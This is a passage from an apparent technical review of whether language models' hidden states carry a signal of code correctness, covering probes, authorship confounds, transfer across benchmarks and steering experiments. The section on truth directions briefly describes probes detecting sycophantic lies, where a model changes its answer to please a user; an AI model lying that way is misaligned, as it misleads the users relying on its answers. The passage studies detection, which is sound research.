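The ordinary direction may mostly separate the benchmark's programs from model-written ones. This is an inference from the published results, and neither study tests it. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues note that their experiments use candidates from different sources, and that this may partly explain why some results diverge.

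If the direction tracks authorship, removing the difference in authorship from the fitting pairs should destroy its ability to find the canonical solution. This happened on BigCodeBench, where the mutant direction scored 19.6% and directions fitted on the synthetic tasks, where one model wrote both programs, also averaged about chance. A direction fitted on MBPP+ pairs, which contrast a benchmark's programs with GPT-4's, stayed above chance.

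HumanEval does not fit this pattern. Directions fitted on mutants or on synthetic pairs picked the canonical solution well over 40% of the time, although neither source could have produced a direction that detects the benchmark's authors. If HumanEval's solutions were in the models' training text, a direction fitted on its mutants could be separating familiar text from altered text. That can't explain the result for the synthetic pairs, which contain no HumanEval solutions.

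The rewritten mutants are also evidence against the authorship explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B restyled only incorrect programs, which should have reintroduced a difference in authorship. If that difference explained the signal, accuracy on BigCodeBench should have risen, but it did not. This evidence is limited because rewritten mutants made up at most about a third of the incorrect programs used for fitting. The rewrites also had to fail in exactly the same way as the original mutants, which probably favoured light rewrites whose code might still resemble the benchmark's more than a model's.

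Openia was trained on programs written by a single model, and it still improved the choice between programs for the same task by 4 to 6 percentage points. Some information about correctness is therefore available even when authorship cannot distinguish the programs. But Openia is a neural network trained on many more programs, so this does not show that a direction fitted on 46 benchmark pairs captures the same information.

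### Ranking a model's own programs

One experiment in the 2025 study bears more directly on authorship. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had each of the four models write ten programs for every test task at temperature 1, then ranked each model's own programs using the directions from the first of their ten splits. Because one model wrote all ten candidates, a direction that tracked only authorship could not distinguish between them.

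They compared the directions with a random choice, token likelihood, stated confidence and RankEF, a separate model trained to rank programs. RankEF learned from the results of running programs for 5,000 other tasks, and preparing it took 172 hours of computing time. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked programs that passed the tests. For stated confidence, it shows the result from the better of the two question formats.

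| Benchmark | Model | Random | Token likelihood | Stated confidence | Fitted on same benchmark | Fitted on MBPP+ | Fitted on synthetic tasks | RankEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Mistral | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
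| HumanEval | Mistral | 38.0 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 35.5 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 64.5 | 80.2 | 26.4 | 85.1 | 28.1 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 35.5 | 39.7 | 31.4 | 35.5 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | 76.9 | 76.0 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 80.2 | 75.2 |

On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted on the same benchmark did worse than random for all four models, although the same kind of direction had picked the canonical solution more than half the time in the four-candidate test. A mismatch between damaged copies and independent attempts can't explain this drop, because the direction was both fitted on independent attempts and used to rank them. Authorship can explain the drop, and the direction could do worse than random if it gives high scores to code that is unusual for a language model and a model's unusual programs are more often wrong.

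This comparison includes few successes because the researchers kept only tasks that three much stronger models had failed. The percentages correspond to 5, 18, 3 and 25 successes out of 367 tasks for the direction, and 13, 21, 6 and 28 for the random choice. Across the four models, the totals are 51 and 68 successes in 1,468 choices, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The random figures also appear to come from a single random pick per task, because they all match whole numbers of tasks, so they are noisy too.

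The directions fitted on synthetic tasks did better, with 81 successes on BigCodeBench, although each was fitted on only five pairs. In the four-candidate test, where authorship reveals the answer, ordinary pairs did far better than synthetic ones. That reversal is the best available evidence that authorship matters on BigCodeBench. But both results for the model's own programs come from one split, all four models were tested on the same tasks, and the researchers report that only a few of their ranking comparisons were statistically significant.

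The BigCodeBench direction was more useful when programs below the top-ranked one also counted. For Qwen, at least one of the two highest-ranked programs was correct on 10.1% of tasks, compared with 6.8% for RankEF, and at least one of the top five was correct on 16.9%. A direction with no information about correctness would probably not beat a trained ranker when the top two programs counted.

The results on HumanEval are more mixed. Choosing among Qwen's programs with the HumanEval direction instead of at random raised success from 64.5% to 85.1%, a gain of 25 tasks. Choosing by token likelihood reached 80.2%, so much of the gain may have come from avoiding the stranger programs that temperature 1 produces. Asking Qwen for one program at a low temperature also gave 85.1%. For OpenCoder, the HumanEval direction lowered success by 13 percentage points.

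Together, these results make it likely that authorship, or something closely tied to it, contributes to the ordinary direction's accuracy on BigCodeBench, though how much is unknown. Authorship can't fully explain the direction's accuracy on HumanEval.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Authorship and correctness need to vary separately, so each task should have a correct and an incorrect program from the benchmark's authors, and another such pair from a language model. Most of these programs already exist. The canonical solution and its incorrect mutants provide the first pair, and models have written both passing and failing programs for many of the same tasks.

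Comparing a mutant with a model-written program that passes the tests would best distinguish correctness from authorship. The passing program should score higher if the ordinary direction tracks correctness, and the mutant should score higher if it tracks authorship. Comparing passing and failing programs from the same model would then show how much accuracy remains when authorship is held constant.

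A simpler check is whether the ordinary direction separates canonical solutions from their mutants. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested the mutant direction on ordinary candidates but not the reverse. Accuracy well above 50% would show that the ordinary direction responds to small bugs even when author, style and algorithm stay the same. A result near 50% would be less informative, because the direction might respond only to larger mistakes.

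A stricter design keeps the program the same and changes the task. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) contains suitable material, though it was built for a different purpose. It includes 20 kinds of task whose description allows two rules. For example, "remove duplicates from a list" leaves open whether to keep the original order or sort the result. For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, the example output is 3, 1, 2 if the order is kept and 1, 2, 3 if the result is sorted. A program that keeps the original order is correct in the first case and incorrect in the second.

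Their study doesn't use probes, but one could be added. Let *P* be a program that follows rule A and *Q* one that follows rule B, and let *s*(*P* | A) be the score of *P* when the prompt specifies rule A. The quantity to compute is

*D* = [*s*(*P* | A) − *s*(*Q* | A)] − [*s*(*P* | B) − *s*(*Q* | B)]

Suppose the style of *P* adds 3 to its score, the prompt for rule A adds 1 to both programs, and being correct adds 2. The four scores, in the order of the formula, are 6, 1, 3 and 2, so *D* = 5 − 1 = 4, which is twice the effect of correctness. If correctness had no effect, the scores would be 4, 1, 3 and 0, and *D* would be 3 − 3 = 0. Anything that depends only on the program, such as its author or length, cancels out, and so does anything that depends only on the prompt.

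The rule would have to appear in words as well as in example outputs, because Liang and colleagues found that models often ignore the outputs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which the correctness studies also used, wrote programs that followed both sets of outputs in only 11% of cases. When the description stated the rule, the model followed rule A 84% of the time and rule B 65%. With example outputs alone, *D* could be near zero because the model had missed the rule, even if it represents correctness.

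Even if *D* is positive, the direction might respond to matches between related words, such as "ascending" in the prompt and `sorted` in the program, rather than to what the program does. Using rules about boundaries, such as whether a range includes its upper end, would make such matches less likely. This design can show that a direction responds to correctness, but the comparison of authors is still needed to show how much authorship contributed to the 56.7%.

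### Length and difficulty in forecasts

A probe that forecasts success from the prompt can't rely on who wrote the program, because no program exists yet, so its main confounds are properties of the task. Di Cicco controlled for one of these, prompt length. Using only the training tasks, he fitted a straight line to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. The probe's AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, still far above the 0.657 from length alone. Three more flexible models based on length did no better.

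However, Di Cicco did not control for difficulty. His tasks ranged from easy to hard, and two prompts of the same length can pose problems of very different difficulty.

Kirin shows how much a control for difficulty can change such a result. He studied logic puzzles and maths problems using a looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. He had the model generate the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, kept only the attempts in which no answer had yet appeared, and trained a probe to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. On the first set of logic puzzles, the probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

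He then generated 1,164 new puzzles and added six facts about each one to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the AUC by 0.153 without these facts, but by only 0.053 with them (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline alone reached 0.681, almost the same as the hidden states alone (0.683).

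Difficulty did not fully explain the signal, however. Kirin also compared correct and incorrect answers that the same model had given to the same puzzle, which held both difficulty and authorship constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of the 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline.

Further checks weakened the case that this result reflects a hidden judgment of correctness. Across all 237 pairs from these puzzles, the probe succeeded 76% of the time when the incorrect attempt reached its answer first, but only 52% when it did not. A simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens did about as well. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect early signs in the text that the model is about to give a quick, wrong answer. The comparison within puzzles was inconclusive for a set of maths problems and for a second version of the model.

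The same comparison is impossible for Di Cicco's probe, which gives every attempt at a task the same score. One could instead test the probe against a stronger baseline, such as LiveCodeBench's difficulty ratings or a different model's success rate on the same tasks. If adding the probe to that baseline still improved the forecast, the model's hidden states would contain information about which tasks are hard for this particular model, beyond what makes a task hard in general.

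## Does a signal found on one set of programs work on another?

Someone checking new code rarely has tested programs of the same kind on which to fit a direction, so they would have to fit it on other programs and hope that it transfers. In both studies by Ribeiro and his co-workers, how well directions transferred depended heavily on the test benchmark. Directions fitted on other data often worked on HumanEval, sometimes better than those fitted on HumanEval itself. On BigCodeBench, many did no better than guessing and some did far worse.

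### Directions from outside sources

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used two outside sources. The first was the 97 MBPP+ tasks for which they had a failing GPT-4 attempt. They used 24 of these tasks at a time for fitting and 24 for choosing the layer. The second was a synthetic set, for which Llama-3.2-11B generated 20 tasks and a correct and an incorrect program for each. They used five of these tasks for fitting and five for choosing the layer.

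In the 2025 study, directions found on MBPP+ picked the correct program on 26 to 48% of BigCodeBench tasks, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 56% for in-distribution directions. On HumanEval, the ranges were 32 to 40% and 41 to 61%. The synthetic directions were inconsistent. Qwen's scored 12.2% on BigCodeBench but 63.0% on HumanEval, where its in-distribution direction scored 60.7%.

The outside fits had small standard deviations, below one point on BigCodeBench, which the researchers took as a sign that these fits capture more general features. But each figure is the deviation of averages over four directions, and the averaging hides most of the differences between them. For the same recipe on BigCodeBench, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues report deviations of 3.6 to 7.6 points with MBPP+ and 1.9 to 12.2 with the synthetic tasks.

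Their 2026 sweep repeated the outside fits with every recipe. The table gives average selection accuracy in percent over all recipes and models.

| Fitted on | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 52 | 50 |
| MBPP+ | 35 | 43 |
| Synthetic tasks | 22 | 42 |

They also divided the variation in accuracy among three groups of choices. On BigCodeBench, the fitting data accounts for 75%, the construction of the direction (method, read-out location and framings) for 16% and the model for 9%. On HumanEval, the fitting data accounts for 18%, construction for 42% and the model for 40%. These shares depend on which sources they compared, and BigCodeBench's 75% would probably be smaller without the synthetic tasks.

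The averages don't show how well some recipes transfer. The next table gives results for two models with one such recipe, a mean difference at the last token with the same framing for fitting and testing.

| Tested on | Model | Framing | Fitted on same benchmark | Fitted on MBPP+ | Fitted on synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | Neutral | 54.1 | 23.2 | 24.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen | Concept | 68.7 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
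| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | Neutral | 48.6 | 19.1 | 22.9 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | Concept | 65.1 | 41.2 | 32.8 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | Neutral | 74.5 | 79.1 | 59.5 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | Concept | 61.3 | 51.4 | 62.5 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | Neutral | 65.4 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| HumanEval | OpenCoder | Concept | 54.0 | 37.0 | 57.5 |

With the neutral framing, directions fitted on MBPP+ did better on HumanEval than directions fitted on HumanEval itself, for both models. Directions fitted on just five synthetic pairs reached 70.5% with OpenCoder. But with Qwen, the MBPP+ directions scored 79.1% on HumanEval and 23.2% on BigCodeBench. Both tests used the same recipe, the same fitting programs and a layer chosen on MBPP+, so only the test programs can explain the difference.

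One plausible reason is that MBPP+ and the synthetic tasks resemble HumanEval's short exercises more than BigCodeBench's library-based tasks. HumanEval's failing attempts also came from small models, whose mistakes may be easier to recognise.

Using outside programs to choose the layer also lowers accuracy. Averaged over the mean-difference recipes, MBPP+ directions scored 35.2% on BigCodeBench at the chosen layer and 49.2% at the best layer. For the synthetic directions, the scores were 21.5% and 40.5%. The best-layer scores are upper bounds, but they show that a useful direction often existed at a layer other than the one chosen.

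### Scores far below chance

Some synthetic directions did much worse than guessing on BigCodeBench. The lowest score in the sweep, 9.5%, came from a mean difference at the last token, fitted with the function framing and tested with the concept framing. That is about 35 successes in 367 tasks, compared with about 92 from guessing. Chance variation in the test tasks can't explain a gap that large. With the same setup, Qwen scored 62.9% on HumanEval.

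Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues describe the synthetic average of 22% as chance level, but the average differed by framing. It was about 26%, close to chance, with the neutral testing framing and about 18% with the concept framing, where 40 of the 48 results were below 25%. An average near chance can therefore include many directions that consistently rank wrong programs above correct ones.

A direction whose selection accuracy is far below 25% still carries information, but with the wrong sign: it tends to score correct programs lower than incorrect ones, as token likelihood does on BigCodeBench. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a selection accuracy of 9.5% means that the correct program outscores any one incorrect program only about 29% of the time. Reversing the direction would then raise selection accuracy to about 48%. The published figures aren't enough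 to confirm this, because the correct program might usually come second or third instead of last. Reporting pairwise accuracy as well would settle it.

A difference in length could produce such a reversal, as the made-up numbers below illustrate. They use the mean difference from the earlier example, (1, 2), which gives length twice the weight of correctness. In each test set, correct programs are still 1 higher on correctness, and only the length difference changes. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 within each class.

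| Length difference in the test set (correct minus incorrect) | Average gap in score | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | (1 + 4) / √5 = 2.24 | 65% |
| 0 | (1 + 0) / √5 = 0.45 | 32% |
| −2 | (1 − 4) / √5 = −1.34 | 9% |

The same direction scores 65% or 9% depending on whether correct programs are longer or shorter than incorrect ones, although the hidden states contain the same correctness information in both cases.

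Any property associated with correct programs in one dataset and incorrect programs in another would have the same effect. Predictability could be such a property here, as it could for the mutants, if a model assigns low probability to the incorrect synthetic programs. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't explain why the reversal appears mainly with the concept framing.

The signal also seems to have reversed when all the candidate programs came from the same model. In the 2025 ranking experiment, Qwen's MBPP+ direction chose a passing program from Qwen's own HumanEval attempts on 28.1% of tasks, compared with 64.5% for a random choice. The same kind of fit had scored 39.6% in the four-program test, above chance. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues suggest that one well-fitted direction can rank solutions on new tasks without in-distribution data, but this result shows that a direction transferred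 this way can do much worse than chance.

A wrong sign is easy to correct, but detecting it requires some labelled programs from the new source. Without them, a user can't tell a direction that would score 63% from one that would score 9.5%.

### Transfer between a model's own programs

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, a November 2026 study by Campos, Klassert and Ulges, tests transfer without changing which model wrote the programs. Two larger open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per task and then judged their own programs. The researchers moved predictors between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and between Python, C++ and Java versions of the same LiveCodeBench problems. They kept all programs for a problem in the same part of the data and repeated the experiments on three partitions.

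The study distinguishes program correctness from verdict correctness, which is whether the model gives the right answer, "Yes" or "No", when asked if a program is correct. If the model answers "No" for a broken program, the program is incorrect but the verdict is correct.

For program correctness, Campos and colleagues compare a logistic probe with a PCA direction. They train the probe on 512 passing and 512 failing programs, using the last token of the judging prompt. They fit the PCA direction on one passing and one failing program per problem, using the concept prompt from the 2025 study. They also compare both methods with a baseline that needs no labels, the probability that the model gives to "Yes". In each table cell, the first AUC comes from fitting on the same benchmark or language as the test, and the second from fitting on a different one.

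| Model | Predictor | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on LiveCodeBench | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Logistic probe | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.84 → 0.70 | 0.88 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Coder | PCA direction | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.84 → 0.73 | 0.81 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Probability of "Yes" | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| gpt-oss | Logistic probe | 0.65 → 0.58 | 0.79 → 0.69 | 0.86 → 0.69 |
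| gpt-oss | PCA direction | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.68 | 0.76 → 0.67 |
| gpt-oss | Probability of "Yes" | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.69 |

Neither method transfers better in every case. The logistic probe usually scores higher on familiar programs, but its score drops more when the language changes. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe's score fell by 0.09 and the PCA direction's by 0.01, which left the PCA direction slightly ahead. Between benchmarks, the better method depends on the model and the direction of transfer. Because the methods also differ in prompt and amount of data, these results don't show how much of the difference comes from the fitting formula.

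The researchers conclude that the signal for program correctness transfers between benchmarks, and every transferred AUC is above 0.5. But the transferred probes have little practical advantage, because none clearly beats the probability of "Yes", and on LiveCodeBench that baseline is well ahead for Qwen3-Coder.

Much of the signal that transfers also reflects the difficulty of the problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a logistic probe given only the problem, before any code was written, had an AUC of 0.89 on familiar languages, the same as the probe given the program. To remove the effect of difficulty, Campos and colleagues compared passing and failing programs for the same problem. When the language changed, this within-problem AUC was 0.58 to 0.64 for every method, although one of their comparisons gives 0.54 for Qwen3-Coder's logistic probe. Under the normal approximation used above, an AUC of 0.58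 to 0.64 corresponds to choosing the correct program out of four about 33 to 39% of the time. They don't report within-problem figures for a change of benchmark, which the August study tested.

### When trust in a verdict reverses

Predictors of whether a verdict was correct did not transfer between benchmarks. The logistic probe's AUC fell from 0.83 on LiveCodeBench to 0.48 on BigCodeBench for gpt-oss, and from 0.70 to 0.48 for Qwen3-Coder.

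The published pass and acceptance rates suggest why this happened to gpt-oss. About 80% of its LiveCodeBench programs passed, but it accepted only 45% of all the programs. Combined with its accuracy as a judge, these rates imply that 89% of its "Yes" answers were right, but only 27% of its "No" answers were. A rule that predicts every "Yes" is right and every "No" is wrong would have an AUC of about 0.81. On BigCodeBench, 59% of the "Yes" answers and 64% of the "No" answers were right, so the same rule would have an AUC of about 0.47. The probe's AUCs are close to these values, so it may have learned little more than whether the model answered "Yes" or "No". The match is approximate because the rates come from only one of the three partitions.

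One approach made verdict predictions more robust, but only for Qwen3-Coder and only across languages. It restricts a probe to a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that changes the model's answer when copied from one program's run into another's. In a new language, this probe had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a probe on the whole hidden state and 0.64 for the model's confidence. It had no consistent advantage for gpt-oss, and it did not outperform the best other methods at predicting program correctness.

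The November study supports the August finding that performance depends on the programs used for fitting and testing, and extends it to larger models. It also qualifies that finding, because a predictor can transfer well by detecting hard problems but help little in choosing between programs.

BigCodeBench provides another comparison. The August study's average selection accuracy of 52% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 74% under the normal approximation. When one model wrote both the passing and the failing programs, the PCA direction's AUC was only about 0.6, even though the benchmark stayed the same and difficulty was available as a clue. The models, tasks and prompts differ between the studies, but we would expect this gap if authorship had helped in the four-program test.

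### The dispute over truth directions

Researchers who study true and false statements in ordinary language have met the same problem and drawn different conclusions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, argued that a nearly universal boundary separates true statements from false ones inside models. A logistic probe they trained on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, was right 82% of the time on that dataset but 54% on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained on more than 40 datasets instead, accuracy rose to about 70% on kinds of task the probe had not seen. The variety of datasets mattered more than their size, and about ten examples from each were enough for good results.

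Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao and co-workers as finding uneven generalisation across logical transformations, which are changes to a statement's logical form. Negation is the standard example. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes fitted on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger and co-workers later explained such failures by proposing that models represent truth along two directions instead of one.

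Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). But their AUCs were only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to please a user, and on an "expectation-inverted" set, where the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the other kinds of truth, which is below chance because the researchers had reversed which statements counted as honest.

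A single probe trained on all the domains worked on each of them, so two domains may share a direction even when a probe trained on one works poorly on the other. Ying and colleagues then removed the shared directions and found other directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere.

A covariance-weighted cosine, which is close to the correlation between two probes' scores described earlier, predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56). Part of the weighted cosine's success follows from how the comparison is set up. A probe trained on the test domain separates its classes almost perfectly, so another probe that agrees with it will be right nearly as often.

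In their comparison of base and chat models, probes trained on factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 0.62 after it had been trained for chat. The method was the same, so how far a direction generalises depends partly on the model, and in particular on how it was trained.

Each view makes a different prediction for code:

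- If there is a nearly universal boundary, a direction fitted on many varied sources should work on an unseen benchmark, even if directions from single sources fail.
- If generalisation is uneven, failures should follow particular differences between programs, such as whether they call libraries or whether the bug is a wrong condition or a missing one. Adding more data of other kinds would not fix them.
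- If directions form a spectrum, a pooled direction should work on every source included in the fit, and benchmark-specific directions should remain after its removal. A new kind of program could still defeat it.

The contrast between HumanEval and BigCodeBench rules out the simplest universal view, that any source of programs leads to the same direction. It doesn't show which of the other possibilities is right, because Ribeiro and his co-workers didn't fit a direction on several sources at once in either study. A direct test would be to fit one direction on HumanEval, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and synthetic tasks together, then evaluate it on BigCodeBench.

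However, pooling finds whatever the sources have in common, which may not be correctness. In both the HumanEval and MBPP+ pairs, the passing and failing programs differ in authorship in the same way. The data from Liu, Chen and colleagues have a similar problem, since GPT models wrote many of the false answers but not the true ones. A pooled direction could therefore look universal because it separates programs or answers by author. To rule this out, the fitting set would need passing and failing programs from the same model, as in the November study, and so would the test set.

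## Does the model itself use the signal?

Probes only read hidden states. To find out whether a model uses a correctness signal, researchers have to change those states and see whether the model writes better or worse programs. Several teams have done this with supposed correctness signals. Their changes often broke working programs and rarely repaired faulty ones, and much of the damage may have had little to do with correctness.

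### Information a model carries but does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small neural networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so information about tense could not help. They then fitted a probe to recover the tense of other sentences from the networks' hidden states. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, almost the same as the 82.9% for a network trained on equally many examples of mixed tense.

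Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which earlier training on other text had shaped. With random initial vectors, the probe was only about 61% accurate on the same type of network. A network can therefore carry information about its input that it doesn't need, and a code model could carry traces of correctness in the same way.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, uses particular properties encoded in its hidden states. To remove a property, they fit a linear classifier to predict it, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always giving the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words without the property.

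A probe correctly predicted whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. But deleting this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result applies only to the layer they edited.

Deleting information about word classes, such as noun and verb, from BERT lowered its word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. This removed 264 directions, and removing 264 random directions lowered accuracy only to 90%, so most of the loss came from the particular directions removed. The random comparison matters because removing many directions can sharply lower accuracy whichever ones they are. Deleting information about grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and left an accuracy of 7%, but removing 738 random directions left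 only 12%.

A second control checks whether the deletion also destroyed other information. The researchers gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its final step. For word classes, accuracy recovered fully, so the loss of word-class information was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

### Steering and ablation, step by step

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states, while ablation removes whatever part of them already lies along it. If *v* is the direction scaled to length 1 and *a* is the strength of the push, then

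steering: *h* becomes *h* + *a* *v*

ablation: *h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

In the first toy example, the direction was (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1, and a program with the hidden state (6, 3) scored 6. Steering with *a* = 2 changes the hidden state to (7.2, 4.6), which scores 8. Ablation changes the original hidden state to (2.4, −1.8), which scores 0.

In a steering experiment, researchers fit the direction on one set of tasks and have the model write programs for another set. The model does this once without steering, once steered toward correct programs, and once steered away from them. The researchers then count how many programs pass the tasks' tests in each condition.

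Adding any large vector to the hidden state can disturb a model, so the experiment also needs random vectors of the same length as controls, preferably several. Ablation needs a stricter control, because removing one random direction from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes away only about 1/4,096 of its squared length on average, while a fitted direction may account for far more. A fairer comparison is a direction that accounts for as much of the squared length as the fitted one but does not separate correct from incorrect programs.

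Researchers also need to check whether steering has damaged the model's general ability to write code. A program can fail because its logic is wrong or because it isn't valid code, and measuring the share of programs that compile helps distinguish the two. Fixing programs is more convincing evidence than breaking them because there are many more ways to break a program than to fix it. Even successful steering shows only that a direction can influence the output. The model might not rely on that direction without steering, so ablation is a useful second test.

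### Sparse-autoencoder features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) ran both tests on Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction and, ideally, a single meaning.

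The model wrote one program for each MBPP problem, and 29.9% passed. Tahimic and Cheng searched the last token of the prompt for features that distinguished passes from failures. So these features, like Di Cicco's probe, predict success before the model writes the program.

The best feature for predicting failure had an F1-score of 0.82, while the best for predicting success had only 0.50. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that models represent errors as detectable anomalies but have no corresponding representation of correct code. However, the pass rate explains most of this difference, since always predicting failure would also score 0.82 and always predicting success would score 0.46. Both features had an AUC of about 0.6, so neither was a strong predictor.

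For steering, the researchers chose a feature that was active more often before successful attempts than before failed ones. Adding its direction repaired 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the working ones, or about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 tasks. They had tuned the steering strength to maximise repairs, without counting the programs it broke. One repaired program was supposed to count the characters in a string but had returned zero for each. After steering, it counted them with a loop.

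They propose steering only when the failure feature predicts an error. But that feature's precision and recall imply that it flags about 98% of attempts, so they would steer the model almost every time.

Ablating the steering direction broke 83.6% of the working programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. The researchers take this as proof that the direction is necessary for generating code. But the broken outputs were often just comments or empty strings. In those cases the model had stopped writing code, so the result doesn't show that the direction carries information about correctness. The comparison also uses only one control feature, which came from layer 1, while the steering direction came from layer 16. Other layer-16 features that are active about as often and as strongly would be a better control.

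In a further test, ablating the control fixed 5.5% of failing programs, more than the 4.04% that targeted steering had fixed. The two interventions differ, but the result shows that an arbitrary change to a model can repair a few programs by luck.

### Attribution graphs

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, studied the computation behind each line of code. They replaced part of every layer in a Gemma-2-2B chat model with an approximation built from sparse features. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and represented these contributions as weighted links in a network called an attribution graph. A classifier then used summary statistics of each line's graph, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected, to predict whether the line was correct.

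The classifier's AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, while confidence scores and similar measures reached at most 0.59. When He and colleagues trained it on one language and tested it on another, the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.62. They did not compare the graphs with an ordinary probe or with a classifier that reads only the text of the line. Their labels came from GPT-4o's judgment of each line instead of from tests, so the classifier may partly predict which lines GPT-4o labels as suspicious.

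They also claim that the graphs capture causes of errors. Their evidence is the repair of a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The model had written `high = mid`, which can make the loop run forever. When the researchers switched off one feature, which they interpret as "greedy matching", the model wrote the correct line, `high = mid - 1`. They mention other successful repairs but don't give a success rate or a control with other features. Random changes also repair some programs, so a single repair can't show that this feature caused the bug.

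### Steering a diffusion model

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the test with the best controls, on six diffusion models for code. These models fill in masked positions over many steps, so a correctness signal could appear while the program can still change.

The researchers averaged hidden states over each program and computed the mean difference between passing and failing attempts by the same model. They compared only attempts at the same problem, which kept authorship and difficulty constant. The peak AUC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across models. For DiffuCoder-7B, a probe also separated small edits that broke a program from edits of the same kind that didn't, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks.

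The probe had little advantage over the model's own confidence. In one comparison on DiffuCoder, the probe's AUC was 0.842, against 0.838 for a confidence score. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which is not a diffusion model, confidence did slightly better (0.703 against 0.677). The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, and the researchers chose the probe's layer using the same data they evaluated it on.

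The steering experiments used only DiffuCoder. In the first, the model solved 43.3% of tasks without steering and averaged 42.9% across pushes in ten random directions. A push toward passing programs lowered the solve rate to 38.8%, and a push toward failing ones lowered it to 29.8%. The second experiment used 30 tasks and a push 40% as long as the average hidden state. The table shows how many programs passed the tests and how many compiled.

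| Change to the hidden states | Passed | Compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Toward passing programs | 14 | 24 |
| Toward failing programs | 5 | 16 |
| Toward passing programs, masked positions only | 15 | 25 |
| Toward failing programs, masked positions only | 10 | 21 |
| Random direction | 15 | 22 |
| Opposite of the random direction | 14 | 24 |
| Direction trained to make reference solutions more likely | 5 | 9 |

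None of the attempts to steer the model toward passing programs helped. But with only 15 failing programs, the experiment could easily miss a small benefit. If steering repaired 4% of them, as it did in Gemma, the expected gain would be less than one program.

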